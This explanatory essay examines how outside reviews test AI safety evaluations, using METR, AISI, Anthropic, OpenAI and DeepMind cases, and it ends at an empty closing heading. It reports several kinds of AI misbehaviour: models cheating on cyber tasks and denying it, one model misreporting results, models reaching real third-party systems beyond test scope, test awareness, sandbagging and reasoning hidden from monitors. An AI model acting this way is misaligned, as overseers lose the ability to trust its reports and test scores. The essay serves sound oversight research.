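# How outside criticism of AI safety evaluations can be organised to find real weaknesses

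## What are AI safety evaluation tools, and how can they be wrong?

AI safety evaluation tools are the tests and monitors that developers, government institutes and independent researchers use to judge whether an AI system is dangerous. An evaluation is one or more tests meant to show what a system can do or tends to do. For example, it might test whether the system could help someone build a biological weapon, or whether it will quietly sabotage the work people give it. A monitoring tool checks a system's actions or written reasoning for signs of harmful behaviour while the system is in operation.

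Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, uses evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards it needs, and what the next round of safety training should work on. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that it scored better on tests somebody built, so the claim is only as sound as those tests. Some developers have also made if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specific step, such as pausing training or tightening security, if tests show that a model has reached a stated level of ability. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned in early 2025 that evaluation was not mature enough to be relied on this heavily, and offered grants to improve it.

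Monitors are meant to stop an action before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which one language model reviews another's actions, its chain of thought (the working text a model writes before it answers or acts), or both. Many of these techniques are new, and their limits are poorly understood, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before release. Monitors also need to be evaluated, and the results can make them look more reliable than they are. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes a monitor that missed either 0.2% or 23% of sabotage attempts, depending on how well the testers had prepared the attacks.

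### From a test to a decision

Errors can enter at every stage between testing a model and releasing it, as one result shows. In November 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Mythos 5.2, its most powerful model, had crossed the company's second threshold for biological risk. Part of the evidence was an exercise in which people worked through a scientific problem with the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card, the long document a developer publishes alongside a new model.

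An evaluation can be wrong because its tasks don't measure the ability it is meant to assess. In one evaluation, sixteen participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages and sixteen on one about rare earths, with 16 hours to finish. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria, not people, so using that scenario as a proxy for weapons work requires an argument that success at one goes with success at the other. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. Open Philanthropy's definition requires high scores to go with high real-world performance and low scores with poor performance. Many tasks don't meet that standard. For example, Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, measures a precursor of the most serious cyber abilities but does not directly test whether a model can discover the rare, unknown software flaws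 that elite attackers use.

Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. Better prompts, extra tools, more software around the model or some additional training can all raise a score. In a test for dangerous abilities, weak elicitation is the worrying mistake, because it makes the model look safer than it is. Teams in the Anthropic exercise reported significant operational trouble, which the company attributed to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model. Testers with a smoother set-up and more than 16 hours might have got further, but we don't know how much.

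Someone then has to score the work. Graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. They also estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. These times are hard to estimate because nobody did the work without the model, and a different panel might have given quite different numbers. Automatic scoring can also go wrong, for example when the answer key is wrong or the grader checks only the final answer. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI examined cheated on cyber tasks and that most denied it when asked. If a grader checks only whether the answer is right, a cheating run gets full marks and the score no longer measures hacking skill.

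The statistical summary can mislead when the sample is small. Thirteen of the 16 bacteriophage participants (81%) said they could not have finished in time without the model, but with 16 people the usual 95% interval (Wilson's method) runs from about 57% to 93%. Even that interval is too narrow, because the formula treats the participants as independent and they worked in teams. It also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of scenario, and with only two scenarios there is almost no way to tell how a third would have gone.

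Anthropic concluded from these scores that the model is very good at literature review and computational analysis, poor at judging what is new or important, and below the risk threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but complains that the company never made clear what higher score would have changed its conclusion. This seems to me the weakest step in the reasoning. Without a stated number, the conclusion depends on Anthropic's judgement, and an outsider can't check whether the company would have concluded the same from a higher score. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

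The decision to release a model also assumes that it will behave in use as it did in testing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated scenarios that AISI runs, in which a model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company and testers watch for sabotage of safety research. In one round, neither of two newer Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, attempted sabotage unprompted. AISI declined to conclude that they never would, since it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and the models might have behaved well because they were being tested.

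### Models that recognise the test

That second worry concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, which can make its behaviour in the test unrepresentative. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

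A model can consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought. Anthropic tried to measure how often models do act on it by examining their internal states during behavioural audits. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, a judge connected test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changed those choices, or in which direction.

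It matters whether models behave better or worse when they suspect a test, and the evidence is mixed. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal features of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to suspicion that a scenario was fake. The model then expressed less awareness and misbehaved more, so its awareness had been making its results look better. More recently, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, fell from 34% to 7%, while cheating by its predecessor fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

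Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite bias. All six models they studied at OpenAI did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the test's objective, correctly or not, changed the scores a lot. The two experiments may conflict less than they appear to, since peralice's added line also hints at what the benchmark measures. Because evaluation scores can err in either direction, testers can't correct for awareness by subtracting a few points from every good result.

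### Reasoning that no longer shows

Monitors that read a model's chain of thought are reliable only if the model needs written reasoning for difficult work and cannot tailor what it writes. AISI's December 2026 study tested the first condition with mathematics problems that models had to solve without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems of about six minutes at most.

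The second condition also holds less well than it did. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By December, AISI found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this with explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

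The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better base models to stronger unwritten reasoning, and predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale. OpenAI also treats monitorability as a core part of its safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. As models change, a monitor that passed a fair test can become less effective within months, even if nobody changes the monitor itself, so both criticism and praise of these tools can go out of date.

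### Why builders miss their own errors

Confirmation bias is an obvious source of error, because people check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. The researcher peralice ran into something similar. Fable 5.2 had seemed almost unbelievably honest, so when an automatic grader marked some of its runs as cheating, peralice suspected bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that the grader was right and that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

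Commercial interest pushes the same way. A company that tests its own model also sells it, and finding a danger can mean delay, costly safeguards or no release at all. This can affect the outcome without anyone cheating, if the team investigates a result that blocks the launch more thoroughly than one that permits it.

People inside an organisation find it harder to see the assumptions they share. An outside partner built a set of cybersecurity evaluations for Anthropic. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and in four incidents Claude models got into real third parties' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and identified three of the four incidents. The scan missed a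 set of transcripts with internet access, which included the fourth. Staff found these only in August, while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. Preparing the files for an outsider was enough to expose the gap, without any criticism from METR. A far wider search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, found no other incidents as serious.

### Criticising the tool, and what can come of it

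Using a tool to criticise a model differs from criticising the tool. When AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) uses those runs to assess the model. cheema's complaint, by contrast, is about Anthropic's audit and what a reader can infer from it.

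In practice, it can be hard to tell a real improvement in a model from a fault in the test. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether the reason was better training or awareness of being tested. Better training would mean that the models improved, while awareness would mean that the test became less reliable and the better score reflects that fault.

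Criticism of a tool can have four separate outcomes: someone finds a flaw, the maker admits it, the maker repairs the tool, and the conclusion changes. AISI's own incident involved the first three. In August 2026, AISI reported that its agents had used their internet access against real systems, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that by 1 October AISI had tightened internet controls, added real-time monitoring, reassessed how it designs its tests and resumed most of the paused evaluations. The fourth outcome would be a revised judgement about how capable or dangerous a model is, which better security does not produce by itself.

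Incidents with a long-running model in internal use led OpenAI to reverse a decision, with no outside critic involved. It paused internal deployment, then built new evaluations from the failures it had observed. An unchanged conclusion is not always a failure, however. If a test's maker fixes a real flaw, runs the test again and gets the same answer, that answer deserves more trust than before.

Outsiders can bring criticism to a tool in several ways:

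- In a methodology review, an outsider checks how a company designed, ran and interpreted an evaluation without rerunning it, as in outside reviews of company risk reports.
- Open criticism lets anyone challenge a published measurement in public, which is how most disputes over benchmarks start.
- In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and write down their predictions beforehand.
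- A many-analysts study gives the same data and the same question to independent teams, to see whether they reach the same answer.
- For a registered report, reviewers judge and accept a study's design before any results exist.
- Organisers of a planted-flaw test put errors in on purpose and count how many the reviewers catch.
- A bounty promises payment to anyone who reports a flaw that meets stated conditions.

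## What happens when a company invites outsiders to check its risk evidence?

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, retrain and run on their own machines. Safeguards trained into such a model offer limited protection because a malicious user can train them out. Before the release, OpenAI therefore retrained the model as a malicious user might, to bring out dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, a procedure it called malicious fine-tuning. It then tested whether the retrained model reached the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. METR and other outside reviewers checked the method.

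The outside reviewers saw OpenAI's risk evidence early enough to change it. OpenAI gave them a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial on another model, o4-mini. It ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving their recommendations.

But OpenAI only wanted advice it could use quickly. A recommendation had to concern elicitation or additional evaluations, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days with data the company could obtain. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model, or consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the result. Limits like these make a company more likely to act on the advice, but they exclude criticism that the whole test needs rebuilding.

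METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology evaluations, so a fault in ProtocolQA alone could determine whether a model appeared to be below "High".

| Urgent request | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA results are robust | Fixed a version that had overstated performance and reran all models |
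| Fine-tune on biology data closer to ProtocolQA | Added synthetic protocols into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Show how biology and cyber scores change with more computing per question | Published this for one evaluation |
| State the attacker's computing power, expertise and access to data | Defined the attacker in its paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only not to refuse |
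| Give clear criteria for "High" and justify the use of ProtocolQA | Explained the use of ProtocolQA but published no criteria |

METR counted the first five as implemented and the request for criteria as partly addressed. This was fairly generous, since one plot is less than METR had asked for. Across all 17 recommendations, METR's table lists eight as implemented and OpenAI counted nine, perhaps because OpenAI included the partly addressed request.

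OpenAI adopted five of METR's six urgent recommendations but only three of the other eleven. It adopted five of the seven recommendations on elicitation, two of the six on additional evaluations and one of the three requests for information. It did not adopt the one safeguard METR proposed. Each recommendation was supposed to fit into 14 business days, but doing all six additional evaluations at once may well have taken longer.

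The request for clear criteria bore most directly on the conclusion, but it was the least successful. OpenAI first replied that it decides whether a model is "High" through a holistic process that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published its paper, OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR hopes that OpenAI will open those thresholds to outside scrutiny. Mowshowitz made much the same complaint about Anthropic's biology tests.

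The review reached three of the four outcomes. The repair to ProtocolQA is the clearest case because OpenAI reran every model on the corrected version. METR reports no change in OpenAI's judgement of how dangerous gpt-oss was, and it was not asked to assess that judgement. Readers also can't see everything that happened to the request for criteria. METR had compared the published paper with the earlier draft on this point, but OpenAI, which had to approve the post, asked METR to remove the comparison.

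### Anthropic's sabotage reports

Anthropic's risk reports set out the whole argument that its models are safe enough, and METR reviews the reasoning as well as the tests. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

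METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the key conclusion, a significant issue adds real uncertainty about a claim without undermining the conclusion, and a critical issue puts the conclusion in doubt. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so at least 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared in the final version.

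The most useful discovery came when METR listed the assumptions its assessment depended on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. One assumption was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought. Such penalties can teach a model to stop mentioning bad intentions without giving them up, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would then find nothing wrong. Anthropic first indicated that these penalties had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that they might not have been, and revised parts of the report.

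In that exchange, a follow-up question was enough to get a flaw admitted and corrected, but the conclusion didn't change. METR still thought that Opus 4 might reason about misaligned goals without writing the reasoning down, and the training pressure made this more plausible. But it considered Opus 4 too limited for that to create a significant risk of sabotage, so it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. METR could check few of Anthropic's answers for itself, though it did interview one employee, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist.

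By March 2026 METR was publishing two versions of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which concerns Claude Opus 4.6. One version reviews the report Anthropic first sent, and the other reviews the revised report. METR had shared a draft of its review with Anthropic on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised report six days later. METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues from its review, along with one that private correspondence had already largely settled.

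One of the two significant issues was that Anthropic had looked for sources of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR pointed out that other stages of training could produce such goals too. In its review of the February report, METR only "mostly" agreed that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, but it agreed outright after the revision. The other issue was that Anthropic hadn't stated clearly, in a testable form, which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

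METR still had two larger objections after the revision. It thought that evaluation awareness made the alignment tests weak evidence, and that a small survey of Anthropic employees would not reliably catch dangerous new abilities. A company can fix a gap in its reasoning within a week, but it would need new experiments to answer either of these objections, and the revision contained none that satisfied METR.

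Without being asked, Anthropic also told METR privately that its experiments with SHADE-Arena had methodological problems. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and Anthropic said Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's performance on the test, but slightly more inclined to expect that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

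### The survey of sixteen employees

In May 2026, METR published a review of another Anthropic document, the February 2026 Risk Report, which examined the employee survey in much more detail. The review covered the report's section on automated research. A model that could do research by itself might speed up AI development or weapons work beyond anyone's ability to manage it. Anthropic argued that the risk of such a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, was very low.

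Anthropic no longer had good tests for this, because Opus 4.6 scored too close to the top on most of its autonomy evaluations for the results to rule anything out. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members instead. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

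METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows that survey result establishes little, because the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and a colleague who put it at 45% would have given the same answer. Even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very small, as Anthropic needed to show. METR suggested adding a "very unlikely" option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

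The result had not been unanimous at first either, as five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Three thought a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible, according to system card figures that METR had quoted in March. Anthropic messaged the five directly to clarify what they had meant, and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

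That may be true, but Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other eleven may have misread the question in the opposite direction, and nobody asked them. If a company rechecks only the alarming answers, their number can fall but not rise. Employees may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think this pressure was strong here, although it saw only summaries of the messages.

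One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and in its summary it counted the missing answer as a "no". It should have said that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR had also got this wrong in March, when it wrote that all five changed their answers to negative ones. The true count came out only in the correspondence for the later review.

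The wording of the survey may have pushed people in the same direction. Participants were told at the start that Anthropic would use it to rule in or out ASL-4, a higher level in the company's safety rules. The heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees can judge such things well, because it had learned from its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity not to trust people's own estimates very far. It wanted a larger sample as well, which would give a better picture of what Anthropic's staff believe, though they could still all be wrong.

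Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, assuming that a model able to automate dangerous biology, for example, would show that kind of ability in AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but that Anthropic should have argued for it, ideally with evidence comparing the fields. METR's other objection seems more serious. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but AI progress could speed up dramatically without it. Models might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the research direction. Accurate survey answers about whether a model could replace a researcher might not reveal that kind of speed-up.

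### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR ultimately agreed that the risk was very low. Its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 supported that conclusion, and people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. But METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if its only evidence had been Anthropic's report. In that case, it would have asked for much more information and might have classed some of its objections as critical.

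This is consistent, since a weak argument can have a true conclusion, but it limits how useful the agreement is. Months of uneventful public use are decent evidence about Opus 4.6, but they come too late to inform the decision to release it. METR relied on the same kind of evidence in March, when it acknowledged that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public deployment. If a future model can automate research, it could be bad to discover this only after release.

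METR again wrote two versions of its review. The updated one takes into account two corrections that it expected Anthropic to make:

| METR's objection | Severity | In the updated review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Removed |
| The report left out that the software improvements would be "modest" | Minor | Removed |
| The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant | Kept |
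| Staff may be poor judges of what the model could do | Significant | Kept |
| Anthropic gave no argument for using AI research as an indicator | Significant | Kept |
| Progress could speed up greatly without full automation | Significant | Kept |
| Anthropic rechecked only the alarming answers | Minor | Kept |
| The survey's title and headings were leading | Minor | Kept |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor | Kept |

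Each correction changed a sentence. Anthropic would have had to collect new data or add an argument to address the other criticisms, and METR expected neither. The original review found a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence and the updated one found none, so someone who read only the update would think better of Anthropic's report. METR recommends the original, perhaps for this reason, but at least because it covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

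METR found many flaws, and Anthropic disclosed the facts behind the miscount. The repairs were small, and METR described them as expected rather than finished. The conclusion stayed the same, but in this case that is little reason to trust it more, because nobody fixed the survey and reran it.

### Later reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic produced another risk report in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can now demand an external audit of these reports, but it had not asked for one. Outside scrutiny therefore no longer formally depends on management alone. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer registered gains in capability, the same problem that had led to the survey of 16 people.

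METR reviewed two parts of the August report. One covered misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that part in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. After feedback from Anthropic, they made small changes but kept their conclusions.

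The part on automated research got far closer attention. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion and rejected the evidence for it. This time it questioned whether a model was still below a threshold, and if it was not, the company might have to act.

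Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. METR had criticised the February report for leaving out this kind of partial acceleration. That criticism may have contributed to the change of focus, but Anthropic also had an obvious reason of its own, since Claude was by then writing most of the company's production code.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge who was right about the threshold. In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations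 and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Better access probably made this review of Anthropic METR's best informed and the hardest for anyone else to check.

### DeepMind's scheming safety case

Google DeepMind instead published its argument for anyone to examine. Its 2025 safety case for the Gemini 2.5 Pro model deals with scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals. This argument avoids the harder problem of proving that the goals are good.

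Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe what happened when six outsiders took the argument apart. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
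2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion broadly follows if both premises are true, so the reviewers concentrated on what the terms meant and whether the evidence supported each premise. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety-critical engineering in which developers set out their claims, the reasoning that connects them and the supporting evidence. The developers are finished when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

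A defeater is a reason to doubt one step in such an argument. Two of the reviewers each took one branch of DeepMind's argument, went through every element and noted which step each doubt affected. Then they criticised each other's work. The developer can answer a defeater with better evidence or reasoning, or assess the remaining risk and openly accept it. Until it does one or the other, the case is incomplete, however good the other steps are. DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself, which few developers do in public, but it did not estimate the risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

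Some of the reviewers' doubts came from checking DeepMind's references. DeepMind said expert consensus supported its claim that a schemer needs basic situational awareness. The reviewers found that the cited sources supported, at most, the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. DeepMind also claimed that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and cited threat modelling and examples. Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper, only a short analogy with how companies supervise their employees.

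One counter-example is enough to refute a general claim, such as the claim that nobody under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm. The reviewers offered two. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, somebody had access to a sensitive system and the usual controls failed, without any stealth involved.

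These examples are weaker than they look. DeepMind's safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss was less than half that. CrowdStrike's was far above it, but in other work DeepMind had described severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and a day of crashed computers may not qualify. Both incidents were accidents. They show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls, which is a real problem for DeepMind's premise, but a model attempting deliberate harm might still need to hide its actions.

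For DeepMind's test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. This is the ratio P(E | C) / P(E | not C), where C is the claim and E is the evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model incapable of stealth would fail a stealth test 90% of the time, while one capable of it would still fail 60% of the time, because of poor elicitation or because it hid its ability. A failure would then be only 1.5 times as likely from the incapable model, so it should shift a reader's opinion only a little.

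The reviewers gave no probabilities of their own, because these would have been very subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, and weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. This is the problem of construct validity again, and the safety case depends on the stronger claims, which are about real use. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise useful for their own thinking but did not find its output useful.

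Counter-cases are more ambitious than defeaters. A defeater can leave a developer with one step to patch, while a counter-case is a complete argument, with its own claims and evidence, that the safety case does not justify deployment. The team brainstormed several and developed the three most promising:

- DeepMind's evaluations cannot show that an ability is absent. The tests were narrow and less independent than their number suggests, and DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model.
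- Human oversight may not work on AI as it does on employees. Models act faster and in greater numbers, many copies can make the same mistake at once, and the people who check their output get tired or trust it too much.
- Testing the product isn't enough. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power also require evidence about the organisation and the process that produced it, and DeepMind offered none.

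The last of these would apply to almost any developer's safety case, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field. The sandbagging point is more useful to DeepMind, which could run experiments to address it.

The method's effectiveness is harder to judge than the paper suggests. Bloomfield, who helped create Assurance 2.0, was on the review team, and no second group reviewed the same safety case using a different method. The six reviewers read the case independently before they began the structured analysis, but the main text does not separate what they noticed then from what the method added.

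The reviewers also had little contact with DeepMind. One of its researchers clarified the top-level claim before the review started, and the company could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers had to guess at things DeepMind could have told them. They did not know whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They spent part of their four person-months building their own description of the system and its risks. They write that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before continuing.

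The review clearly achieved only one of the four outcomes, the discovery of flaws. Barrett and colleagues thank DeepMind for its openness, but they do not report that it conceded any flaw or revised the safety case. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research, so there may have been no decision for the review to change. They judged the safety case by the stricter standard that a deployment decision would require.

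## What happens when a published AI measurement is criticised in the open?

Anyone can criticise a public measurement without being invited. In March 2025 METR published its own measure of AI ability, the time horizon, and over the following year outsiders examined it about as closely as METR was examining the AI companies.

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily work alone for two hours, and that models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts.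 When it has no reliable human time, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

### The curve and its error bars

METR runs a model several times on each task, records whether it passes, and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a four-hour 50% horizon therefore has an 80% horizon of one hour if β is 1, and 15 minutes if β is 0.5.

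METR reported a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing random samples from its own data, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve to each sample to see how much the estimate varies.

A simplified calculation shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose a model solves seven of 14 tasks that each take a person four hours. The 95% interval for its true success rate, by Wilson's method, runs from 27% to 73%. If β is 1, a 73% success rate at four hours implies a horizon of about 11 hours, while 27% implies about an hour and a half. METR's real fit also uses shorter tasks, which narrows the interval, but its original suite of 170 tasks had only 14 that took between one and four hours and another 14 that took eight hours or more. The upper end is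 especially uncertain because the suite has so few tasks long enough for a strong model to fail.

### What the critics objected to

The small number of tasks was an obvious target for criticism. During 2025 the best models' time horizons moved through the range from one to four hours, so the year's apparent progress depended heavily on the 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours, yet its published horizon was 59 minutes. It had solved none of the tasks that took two to four hours, and although there were only about six of these, they pulled the curve down.

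Critics also thought the measure would be easy to game. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but it had published short descriptions of many of them. A company could train its model on similar problems, and one or two extra successes would noticeably raise the horizon. The company might do this without thinking about METR, because companies already want their models to be good at programming and cybersecurity.

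Another objection was that the logistic curve might be producing the trend. A METR employee replied that other curves gave the same exponential growth. A further objection was that the neat relationship between task length and success might come only from the shortest tasks, which take people between a second and a minute. METR had published its data and code, so a reader removed those tasks and ran the analysis again. The relationship remained but was much looser than the original graph suggested. Each doubling of task length lowered the average success rate by about 7.6 percentage points, compared with 7.2 before, but the line explained only 51% of the variation, down from 83%.

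The writer Nathan Witkin went further in Transformer, an online publication about AI, arguing that the graph could not be saved. One of Witkin's objections to the human baselines was that people with different incentives might have finished the tasks faster, in which case METR's horizons are too long. In the discussion below the article, Witkin said that the graph should not change readers' views, except perhaps those of a reader who doubted that AI was improving at software engineering at all. When a commenter pointed out that METR had found similar trends in other fields, Witkin answered that those benchmarks had the same faults, since annotators had guessed many of the human times and AI companies trained their models for all of the benchmarks.

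Witkin is right that benchmarks with the same faults can't confirm one another, but it goes too far to say that their results shouldn't change our views at all. METR's original upper limit for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was about 10 minutes, and its lower limit for Opus 4.5 was 110 minutes. Even using these limits, the time horizon grew more than tenfold in under three years. Slow human baseliners would lengthen both figures, so the growth rate would change little. Training on similar tasks is a more serious problem because it would raise recent scores most, and the confidence intervals don't account for it.

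The commenter suggested that Witkin write down concrete predictions about the baselines and take them to METR, or to another group willing to repeat the study. Witkin agreed to consider it but was busy.

### METR's reply

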